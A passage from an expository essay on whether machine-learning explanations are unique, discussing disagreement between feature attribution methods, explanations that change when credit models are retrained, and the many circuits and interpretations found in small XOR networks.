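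Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test the model directly. To find out whether more savings would help an applicant, the bank can raise the savings figure in her application in small steps, keep everything else fixed and run the model each time. This takes more computation and answers only that question, but it can outperform far more sophisticated attribution methods.

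Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They begin with all the models that the user considers possible, then remove those that would have made a different prediction for the applicant. An explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining models could classify other applicants. Even exact SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but they are informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow, meaning that it reaches each decision after only a few questions. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, so an applicant can't solve the problem by collecting more.

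Bilodeau and colleagues show that many models can share one attribution. This doesn't refute unicity, which fails when one model has many correct explanations. Their results do make a unique attribution less useful, because people usually want one in order to learn how the model behaves, and they count most strongly against the hope that one list of numbers would serve every purpose. The direct queries give the realist some support because they have definite answers. Whether the score rises with savings doesn't depend on who is asking. The pluralist can reply that nobody knew which queries to run until someone had specified a purpose.

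Sarpong and Commey misread the same theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a few reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, but satisfying them doesn't answer the user's question.

### The disagreement problem

Researchers knew that attribution methods could conflict, but had little evidence of how often this happened to people using them at work until Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 21 said they had often run into disagreement between methods explaining the same prediction. The interviewees cared less about the exact attribution values than about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

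Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the k most important features in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Alice's two SHAP runs had no top-three features in common, so their agreement for k = 3 is 0. If they had shared two, the agreement would be 2/3. The measure ignores order and sign. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if its rank, its sign or both also match.

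The score also depends on how many features there are. One dataset described criminal defendants with seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the lowest possible score was 0.6, and two random lists would average about 0.71. A fairly high score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that two methods agree.

They applied the measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models. Agreement between methods varied widely. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For images divided into regions, SHAP and LIME shared about 95% of their top regions. When two other methods ranked individual pixels, the correlation between their rankings was 0.001, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Krishna and colleagues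 took enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so the kind of sampling error that affected Alice's results probably explains little of the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement came from methods that measure different things. The gradient, which shows how sharply the output responds to each feature, tended to agree with a smoothed version of itself. Gradient times input, which multiplies that response by the feature's value, tended to agree with Integrated Gradients. But the gradient and gradient times input disagreed strongly, as they do for the bank's formula. Its gradient is 3 for savings, 2 for credit history and −1 for the loan, so savings matter most. Multiplying by the refused applicant's values gives 6, 6 and −10, so the loan matters most. The top-one agreement is therefore 0, even though both results are correct.

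Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be true. In the bank's formula, savings have a positive gradient, because saving more raises the score, but a negative attribution when the baseline is the neighbour, because the applicant has saved less. One interviewee called it "a clear disagreement" when bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Those explanations may have conflicted, but their opposite signs alone don't show that they did. Krishna and colleagues suggested that methods may disagree more about complex models because each gives a different false explanation. That may also happen, but true explanations can differ too, even for a model as simple as the bank's formula.

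They also surveyed 24 or 25 people (the paper gives both numbers) about how they dealt with disagreement. Only 14 had met it in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules for picking a method, five had no clear way to decide, and two wanted to measure how well each explanation matched the model. The paper combines the first two groups when it reports that 86% relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations in the survey, they picked SHAP about two-thirds of the times it was an option. Some justified their choices by the theory behind a method, and one preferred Integrated Gradients partly because of its axioms. But axioms can't decide between two methods that each have their own, as the (a + b)³ example shows.

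The samples were small, and the interviewees all worked for American technology and finance companies, so the percentages are weak evidence about practitioners in general, or about practitioners today. The study also kept each model fixed and varied the method, as Thackshanaramana points out, so it doesn't cover rankings that reverse when someone retrains the model.

### What has changed since 2022

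Later researchers have done more to trace the source of the disagreement. Changing the settings of a single method can cause it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, notes that methods which cover up parts of an image give different attributions when the analyst changes how those parts are covered.

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) trace disagreement mainly to how a method fills in absent features and how it credits features that act in combination. They adopt a definition of disagreement that admits only these two causes, so it leaves out sampling error. Their example includes the term 3 × A × B, where A averages zero and B is equally likely to be 1 or −1. When A = 2 and B = 1, the term equals 6. A method that measures the effect of A alone gives A 0, because the positive and negative values of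 B cancel out. A method that gives A full credit for the combination gives it 6. The Shapley value gives A 3, halfway between the two.

If the analyst considers only inputs where B is 1, the term becomes 3 × A, and all three methods give A the full 6. Herbinger and colleagues have built an algorithm that finds such regions automatically, and have used it on real datasets. This helps the case for unicity, since it shows that methods can agree on one attribution when features don't interact or depend on one another. But the agreement comes from narrowing the comparison from all the inputs in the data to those with the same B.

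Others have tried to settle disagreements by voting. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) combined the rankings of ten attribution methods for image classifiers using voting rules from election theory. They tested each ranking by masking its top 20 regions. One measure tracked how well the classifier still performed, with lower scores meaning that the ranking had found more important regions. On a large set of photographs, the best single method scored 0.34, and combining all ten did slightly worse, with scores between 0.35 and 0.39. The scores improved to between 0.30 and 0.32 when Xu and colleagues kept only explanations whose errors roughly fitted the theory behind the voting rule.

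The theory behind these votes assumes unicity, in that there is one true ranking and each method produces a version of it with random errors. Combining the versions then cancels out some of the errors. Xu and colleagues admit that they don't know whether a true ranking exists. They have to use the combined ranking in its place when they check how well the errors fit the theory.

If the methods measure different things, there may be no single true ranking to recover. For the refused applicant, the gradient ranks savings first, credit history second and the loan third, while gradient times input ranks the loan first and the other two tied for second. Adding the ranks puts savings first, the loan second and credit history third. Neither method gave that order, and it doesn't measure what either method measures.

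## Whether an explanation survives retraining the model

Banks retrain their credit models as new loans come in, and the explanation for an applicant can change from one version to the next. This can happen even if the new model is just as accurate and the bank keeps the same attribution method and baseline.

### Why equally accurate models rely on different features

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect. *Can we Agree?* (2023) explains that the name comes from an Akira Kurosawa film that shows one crime from four perspectives. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) defines a Rashomon set as the models of a given type that perform about as well as the best of them. Researchers must choose how large a gap in performance to allow, and *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) notes that they usually tailor the definition to their study. The set can contain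 tens of thousands of models, according to *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024).

Correlated features are a common reason that explanations change when a model is retrained. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income (a) and debt ratio (b), which is debt payments as a share of income, and rescales both so that higher numbers mean lower risk. Applicants who do well on one usually do well on the other. One model computes 3a + b and another computes a + 3b. An applicant with 2 on both features scores 8 in either model, and one with a = 2 and b = 2.1 scores 8.1 in the first and 8.3 in the second. Only applicants with very different values of a and b could show which model is better, and the data contain few of them. For linear models like these, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a lower limit on the variance of the estimated difference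 between the two weights. The limit is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the features, so it is ten times higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at zero.

The feature a model relies on can then depend on chance. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, trains small decision trees one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), the same three researchers argue that this favours whichever feature the first tree happens to use. If that tree uses income, it removes much of the information that income and debt ratio share. The remaining errors slightly favour income, so later trees tend to choose it again. In their experiments, credit became more concentrated on one feature as they added trees to a single sequence, but not when they averaged over separately trained models with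 the same total number of trees.

The size of the effect is less certain. Under idealised assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, or 5.3 times as much at a correlation (ρ) of 0.9. In their tests at that correlation, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the other, depending on tree depth.

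Sampling error, which changed Alice's top three features between two SHAP runs, could also make retrained models look different. To check this, Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different background samples. For 11% of feature pairs, the order of the two features changed in more than a tenth of comparisons. Across 20 separately trained networks, this was true of 87% of pairs, so sampling error can't explain most of the variation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* cautions that when two models make the same decision, different attributions are evidence that they rely on different features, but not proof that they work by different causal mechanisms.

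### The Attribution Impossibility

The Rashomon property is the existence of equally good models that rank the same features in opposite orders. For example, if income and debt ratio are exactly interchangeable in the data, swapping these two inputs in a model that relies more on income produces an equally accurate model that relies more on debt ratio.

Caraker and colleagues use this property to prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many people. A faithful ranking agrees with the model's own attributions, and a stable ranking is the same for every model. A complete ranking always puts one feature of a pair above the other. ("Complete" had a different meaning in the previous section, where it described attributions that add up to a difference in output.)

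The proof is short:

1. By the Rashomon property, one model gives income more credit than debt ratio, and another gives debt ratio more credit than income.
2. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. Suppose it is income.
3. A stable ranking then puts income first for the second model too.
4. A faithful ranking of the second model has to put debt ratio first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts debt ratio first in step 2, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

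Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property. Their wider theory, including the formula for how much credit the favoured feature gets, needs many more assumptions, and translating it into Lean exposed two contradictions in the original ones.

Two models are enough to show the conflict.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Ranking |
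|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.30 | 0.10 | Income first |
| Second model | 0.10 | 0.30 | Debt ratio first |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |

Averaging these two models gives a stable answer, since anyone who does it will find the two features tied. But the tie isn't true of either model, because each relies three times as heavily on one feature as on the other.

Caraker and colleagues present the tie as giving up completeness to keep faithfulness and stability. But under their written definition, a faithful ranking must put income above debt ratio whenever the model gives income more credit, and a tie fails to do that for the first model. Faithfulness and stability therefore conflict even when completeness isn't required. A tie is faithful only in the weaker sense that it never puts features in an order that a model reverses. It is accurate if it means that retraining can reverse the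 order of income and debt ratio, but not if it means that the two matter equally, which is false of both models.

### Averaging as a route to one explanation

Caraker and colleagues call their averaging method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. In the full version, they train 200 gradient-boosting models with varied settings and restrict each tree to 10% to 50% of the features, so that different models rely on different features. They discard the less accurate models, choose up to 30 that differ as much as possible in the features they use, and average their SHAP values. They also report how much each feature's SHAP values vary between models.

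Stability here is the average correlation between rankings from repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. The standard method trains several models and explains the best one. The simplest alternative averages over models that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training.

| Data | Best single model | Averaging over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
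| Artificial, linear, correlation 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Artificial, nonlinear, correlation 0.9 | 0.811 | 0.857 | 0.887 |
| Breast tumour measurements | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |

On the linear data, DASH had no advantage over averaging across seeds, so training the models independently seems to matter more than choosing them carefully. Neither method restored full stability on the nonlinear data. Caraker and colleagues suggest that the models had learned different interactions between features, and that averaging those interactions added noise.

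Some pairs of features keep a stable order only when explanations are averaged over many models. In the tumour data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Single models reversed their order in almost half of comparisons, and averages over 25 models still did so in 30%. Caraker and colleagues report no reversals with averages over 50 models, but they had trained only 50. If they sampled without repeats, every average used the same 50 models, so no two could have differed. By their own formula, reducing this pair's reversals to 5% would take about 120 models.

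A stable average also isn't necessarily correct. On the artificial data, Caraker and colleagues scored accuracy against a "true" importance that divided credit equally among correlated features, which is what averaging tends to produce. They acknowledge this, and say that when a model uses only one of two correlated features, an attribution that credits only that feature is legitimate.

Other methods keep more of the variation. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes several, including model class reliance, which reports the lowest and highest importance a feature has among the good models. In the example above, the range is 0.10 to 0.30 for both features. Variable importance clouds also show how the features' importance varies together. Here they would show that one feature's importance is high when the other's is low, which an average of 0.20 with an error bar would hide.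 *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* similarly argues that work that averages over good models and adds uncertainty bands treats the differences between the models as uncertainty around a single explanation.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 gradient-boosting models on each, differing only in their random seed, and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models ranked the two features' importance in the opposite order from the majority. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68%. The figure was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

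The 68% figure counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both features barely mattered, so it doesn't measure the share of rankings that are unreliable. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that could qualify. The survey covered one kind of model and used datasets collected for benchmarking. Among eight of the datasets, the share with an unstable pair ranged from 50% to 75% depending on the training settings.

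Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss a mildly unstable pair. They put the chance of detecting a pair at their 10% threshold at 32% in some places and about 60% in others. Their table gives 32% for a pair on which 10% of models disagree with the rest, and 60% for one on which 15% do. But the true share of datasets could also be lower than 68%. By the same table, a pair on which only 5% of models disagree has a 7.5% chance of counting as unstable. If such pairs were independent, a dataset with ten of them would have a better than even chance of being counted.

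Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs and no instability, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. They are less clear about how large the difference has to be. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.9, the order changed in 48% of comparisons when the two features' true effects differed by 0.2. In a finer version of the experiment, the order never changed at that difference.

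### The model, the training procedure or the data

Each retrained model can still have its own correct explanation, as with the two models that rated the same defendant as high-risk. The impossibility theorem rules out only a single ranking that is right for every model in the set. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed training process with a fixed seed gives a reproducible ranking, and that SHAP correctly computes Shapley values for each model.

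They sometimes overlook that a different seed produces a different model, which may rely more or less on a protected attribute. They write, for example, that the result of an audit for discrimination "depends on the random seed, not on the model's actual reliance" on the attribute. An audit can therefore be right about the deployed model and wrong about its replacement. Retraining may also change the reason a lender has to give for a refusal, which has legal consequences.

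Whether to average depends on what someone wants to explain. If the bank has deployed the first model, a refused applicant needs to know that income has three times the importance of debt ratio in that model. The tie is irrelevant to her because the bank didn't use the second model to assess her application. Even Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a single model's SHAP values, with a warning about instability, to people debugging that model.

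An average is more useful to a bank that wants to know what its training procedure tends to produce, but the bank should average over models trained the way it trains its own. The full version of DASH hides features from each tree and selects models for their diversity, so its average describes a different procedure. The bank would also learn more from the two separate rankings than from the tie, since it will deploy one model, not an average of several.

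Averaging explanations across retrained models does not necessarily show what causes the outcome. Suppose low income causes people to default, while debt ratio merely tracks income. If half the models rely on income and half rely equally heavily on debt ratio, the two features will have the same average importance. Adding more models of the same kind would make that average more precise, but it would not show which feature causes defaults.

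Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested how the choice of attribution method depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or the data. In the first test, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they calculated the Shapley values by treating the features as independent than when they used conditional expectations, which can give credit to features the model ignores.

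For the second test, they simulated how cancer cells from different patients would respond to a drug. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and made the response depend on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. This time, conditional expectations identified more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. A biologist looking for genes to test would want those candidates.

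Chen and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. Each suits a different target, so their result is compatible with unicity. But if retraining changes the explanation, a scientist can't treat one model's explanation as a discovery about genes, even if it describes the model accurately.

### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

Another approach is to decide what explanations should look like before training the model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. They argue that explanations of ordinary models depend on which of many equally good models training happens to produce. They therefore keep three things the same in every training run: a list of concepts, a way of representing missing words, and a rule for dividing up the output.

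They first compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can recognise, such as sports or sarcasm, and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They then built the model so that its score for each possible output token is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. For example, a score of 5 might consist of 3 from "sports", 1.5 from "celebrity" and a remainder of 0.5. During training, the model also learns to fill in masked words, so researchers can test the effect of removing a word by masking it without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. This deals with one of the main problems in choosing a baseline for SHAP.

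The loss in performance appears modest. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Madsen and colleagues stipulated part of the explanation and found the rest. They chose the concepts and the additive form, and a different library of concepts would have led to a different model with different explanations. But once they had trained the model, the contributions were facts about its computation. An engineer can remove the "sports" contribution and check that the score falls by 3. The choice of concepts changed how the model works, whereas an accountant's choice of rule for writing off a lorry doesn't change how the lorry wears out.

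Explanations that share a vocabulary can still change when the model is retrained. A second run could use the same concepts and reach the same score of 5, but with 1.5 from "sports" and 3 from "celebrity". Each explanation would be exact for its own model. The two simple credit models, 3a + b and a + 3b, have the same problem because they use the same features in the same form but weight them differently, so a different feature matters more in each. Researchers would have to train the model several times and compare the contributions to find out whether they are stable.

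The labels can also be wrong even when the numerical contributions are accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution would still correctly predict how the output changes when someone changes the variable, but a reader would misunderstand why.

Madsen and colleagues claim to make only part of the model understandable. The concepts enter near the end of the computation, after a large conventional network has processed the text. The sum shows how much "sports" contributed to a word, but not how the network identified the text as being about sports. That earlier computation could still have several incompatible explanations.

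## Whether mechanistic criteria pick out one explanation in small networks

If a single network with fixed parameters has several explanations that pass the same test, a believer in unicity can't attribute the differences to a change in the model, as they could when a bank retrains its credit model and gets a different explanation. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first one that passed.

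### Where-then-what and what-then-where

Méloux and colleagues divide mechanistic interpretability into two strategies. In "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit and then works out what it computes. In "what-then-where", a researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for the part of the network that carries it out.

A where-then-what explanation has to pass two tests. The circuit needs a low circuit error:

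circuit error = number of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs / number of inputs

XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit that gets one wrong has an error of 25%, and a perfect circuit has an error of 0. The interpretation of the circuit then has to be a consistent mapping. A mapping assigns each step of a formula to a part of the circuit and specifies which of that part's values count as 0 and which as 1. It is consistent if the translated values match the values in the formula on every input.

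What-then-where relies on interchange interventions, which insert a value recorded from the network on one input into its run on another. The researcher makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and compares its output with the network's. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

### A network in which both XOR formulas score 100%

A made-up network shows how the interchange test works and what it can miss. The network takes two inputs, a and b, and has five units, each either on (1) or off (0).

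- Unit 1 is on if at least one input is 1.
- Unit 2 is on if both inputs are 1.
- Unit 3 copies a.
- Unit 4 is on if units 1 and 3 are on and unit 2 is off.
- Unit 5 is on if unit 1 is on and units 2 and 3 are off.

The output is 1 if unit 4 or unit 5 is on.

| a | b | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
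| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher thinks that this network computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), with unit 1 as the OR step and unit 2 as the AND step. One interchange intervention goes as follows:

1. Run the network on (0, 0) and record the value of unit 1, which is 0.
2. Run the network on (1, 0), where the output is normally 1, but overwrite unit 1 with the recorded 0.
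3. Let the rest of the network continue. Units 4 and 5 both need unit 1, so they stay off and the output is 0.
4. Make the same swap in the formula. With a OR b set to 0, the formula also gives 0, so the two match.

Every other swap of units 1 and 2 also gives a match, because the output is 1 whenever unit 1 is on and unit 2 is off, regardless of unit 3. The interchange accuracy is 100%.

But (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) also scores 100% if the researcher assigns its two steps to units 4 and 5. For example, copying unit 4's value from (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 1, as the formula predicts. Both formulas therefore pass the test on the same network.

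### The counts

In the main experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers between the inputs and the output, with three neurons each.

| Type of explanation | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Interpretations of each circuit | 535.8 on average |
| Perfect minimal mappings | 159, for two candidate algorithms |

A perfect mapping has an interchange accuracy of 100%, and a minimal one includes no unnecessary neurons. Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation, for a task simple enough to learn from a table with four rows.

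There are many interpretations mainly because a neuron's values can be divided into 0s and 1s in many ways. If a neuron takes a different value on each of the four inputs, its values can be divided at three places. Six such neurons allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, some of which the consistency requirement rules out.

The problem got much worse when Méloux and colleagues widened the layers. One median count rose from 38 to 910,000 and another from 8 to 3,700. The counts fell when they trained a network on more tasks, up to four. The problem isn't limited to logic puzzles, since they also found 3,209 circuits in part of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

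Unlike the difference between Alice's two SHAP runs, these results can't come from sampling error, because the XOR network has only four possible inputs and the researchers could try all of them.

The tests still exclude most candidates, but unicity requires them to exclude all but one. The XOR network has 18 connections, and if a circuit may keep or drop each one, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible circuits. Only about one in 3,000 is perfect. Adding a neuron to each hidden layer raises the number of connections to 28 and multiplies the possible circuits by 1,024, so we should expect some growth in the counts.

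### How many of the explanations are rivals

A circuit that works can often gain a connection and still work, and the larger version counts as another circuit, so the 85 circuits are not 85 competing theories.

A perfect circuit also shows only that this part of the network is enough to produce the behaviour. Such claims about different circuits can't contradict each other, just as either of two bridges may be enough to get people across a river. A conflict arises only when someone claims that the full network uses one circuit and not the other. Circuit error can't show that, because it measures behaviour after the researcher has removed the rest of the network.

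Some of the interpretations are also nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues tried not to count interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1, but two of the formulas in their appendix use the same neurons with negated labels. Reading a neuron's high value as "a OR b" leads to the same predictions about the network as reading its low value as "neither a nor b".

Other interpretations do conflict. Suppose a neuron computes a OR b under one interpretation and, cut at a different value, a AND NOT b under another. Both can be consistent mappings, since that test only compares recorded values, but an interchange intervention would separate them. The researcher runs the network on (1, 0) and overwrites the neuron with its value from (1, 1). The output stays at 1 if the neuron works as a OR b, and drops to 0 if it works as a AND NOT b. Believers in unicity therefore have an answer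 to what looked like the hardest case. Many of the 535.8 interpretations per circuit may pass only because the test for them is weak.

The 159 mappings are stronger evidence because they have already passed the interchange test, but with only six hidden neurons in the network, many of them must share neurons. Some may also describe different stages of one computation, as the two apparently competing formulas do in the five-unit network. That network first computes a OR b and a AND b, then uses them to compute a AND NOT b and b AND NOT a. Both formulas are correct about the units they mention. They would be wrong only with the added claim that nothing else in the network matters, which interchange accuracy doesn't test.

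The same point applies when one algorithm appears to be in two places. A letter from Leeds to London may pass through two sorting offices, so the fact that it went through one doesn't contradict the fact that it went through the other. Méloux and colleagues count different locations as incompatible explanations. This is reasonable if each explanation is meant to give the only location, but too strict if a mapping is meant only to give a place where the step happens.

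None of this restores unicity under the standards researchers use. But the counts make the explanations seem to disagree more than they do. Nobody has worked out how many of the 159 mappings would remain after merging those that fit into a single longer account.

### Why more tasks mean fewer explanations

The number of explanations falls as a network learns more tasks, which gives some support to unicity, but the fall could have two causes. The network may have less room for duplicate pathways when the same neurons have to do four tasks, or the standard may be stricter because an explanation has to reproduce four outputs instead of one. To tell these causes apart, a researcher could keep the four-task network fixed and compare the number of explanations for one of its tasks with the number for all four together.

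Spare capacity probably accounts for at least part of the fall. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, listed at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports experiments on small networks trained on Boolean tasks like XOR. Larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits. That last result suggests that many circuits can coexist with a single causal pathway, which is roughly what someone who believes in one explanation up to equivalence would hope to find.

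There is also a general reason to expect harder tests to help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a later paper from the same group as the XOR experiments, treats an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer a set of questions about the network. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can remove others from the list of perfect explanations but never add any. Removing questions therefore cannot reduce several perfect explanations to one.

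### The network or the test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why there can be more than one explanation. Underspecification occurs when there isn't enough evidence to choose between the candidates. It mostly affects methods that only observe the network, such as feature attribution, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination occurs when the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. This mostly affects methods that intervene on the network, and the remedy is to ask more searching questions. The earlier network in which nodes A and B both copy the input is a case of overdetermination.

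When a network contains redundancy, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, but whether that explanation passes depends on the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats identifiability as a property of the test and the network together. According to the paper, realists can still believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, but they need evidence that singles out that algorithm, which the usual tests don't provide.

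Untrained networks offer another way to check whether a test is too lenient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that exhaustive searches have found many incompatible explanations for random networks too. This is limited evidence of leniency, because any network that turns two binary inputs into one binary output computes some Boolean function, even without training, and so has something to explain. It would be much stronger evidence if a test found a mechanism for XOR in a network that doesn't compute XOR.

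### Lagrangians and Hamiltonians

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, when the evidence fits more than one theory. Méloux and colleagues compare it with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics.

Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point and moving with velocity v. The Lagrangian is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the spring:

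L = ½mv² − ½kx²

A physicist adds up L over a path from start to end. The weight follows the path for which a tiny change of route leaves the total unchanged, to a first approximation.

The Hamiltonian is the total energy, written with the momentum p in place of the velocity:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²

Here the physicist goes moment by moment. Position changes at the rate p/m, and momentum changes at the rate −kx.

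Both methods give an acceleration of −kx/m, so no measurement of the weight could favour one of them. Yet they seem to describe the world differently, since one selects a complete path between two fixed points and the other works out the weight's motion from each instant to the next.

The comparison fits neural networks poorly in two respects. First, a physicist can convert one formulation into the other by setting p = mv, so many people would call them one theory in two notations, but there is no such conversion between "the signal runs through A" and "the signal runs through B". Second, a simple intervention distinguishes the two claims about the signal, whereas no experiment could distinguish the two formulations. Much of the underdetermination in small networks may therefore last only until someone runs a better experiment.

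### Accepting whatever works

In slides on their work, Méloux and colleagues set out three ways forward: change the criteria, change what people expect from an explanation, or accept fundamental limits. The pragmatic response is to change the expectation. If an explanation lets people predict and control what a network does, they can use it without asking whether it is the only one.

The five-unit network shows the appeal of this view. If an engineer wants the network to compute OR, she can see from the formula (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) that she should silence unit 2. If she instead wants the output to be 0 when only a is 1, with no other change, she can see from (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a) that she should silence unit 4. Both repairs work, and she needs a different formula for each, so she would lose something by declaring either formula the definitive explanation.

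However, pragmatism doesn't make the choice of test any easier. In the network with two copies of the input, the explanation that mentions only A works for prediction but not for control. A pragmatist therefore has to specify which predictions and edits an explanation must work for. Even then, several explanations may do equally well. A pragmatist can use any of them for that job, but shouldn't assume that they will still agree on the next one.

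*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic stance but adds that useful explanations still need controls. Researchers should run the same method on a comparable random network and report whether the result looks better on the trained network.

### Preferring the simplest

Simplicity, an old criterion for choosing between scientific explanations, isn't enough to pick out one here. Méloux and colleagues found that several candidates remained even when they chose the sparsest circuit. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* later tested training methods that push a network towards using fewer connections or keeping its components separate, and found that these correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

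Choosing the simplest explanation would also be misleading for the five-unit network. Each XOR formula alone is shorter than an account of all five units, but only the longer account predicts the effect of every edit.

### Demanding full causal abstraction

A stricter standard would require the explanation to match the network under every relevant intervention. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's states so that a change to the network has the same effect as the corresponding change to the algorithm. In the simplest version, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

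Real networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the values in a layer and then look for the algorithm's steps in the transformed values. Most use a linear map, which can do little more than rotate the values, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without it. They proved that if alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few more assumptions:

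- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts or digital images can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell which input the network received.
- In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to fit in the algorithm's steps in the right order.

If a layer's values still identify the input, a powerful enough map can decode the input and compute what the algorithm would have computed at that step. The result then appears to have been in the layer already. To intervene, the map only has to find values for the layer that produce the output the algorithm requires.

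They also tried this in practice. In one task, a network was given two pairs of items and had to say whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for two plausible algorithms fell considerably in the third layer of a small trained network, which seemed to show where the network carried out the computation. With more complicated maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so this apparent finding disappeared. The most complicated maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random parameters.

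A lenient test can fail badly by finding an algorithm for a task in a network that can't do the task. Adding interventions rules out some explanations, but this isn't enough if researchers also allow more ways of mapping the algorithm onto the network, which lets more explanations pass.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from a reasonable amount of data or that it would work on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. A third algorithm, which copied the first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map they tried, and they suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem also covers only interventions that use values some input could produce, as interchange interventions do. A standard that let researchers set a neuron to any value would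 be harder to satisfy.

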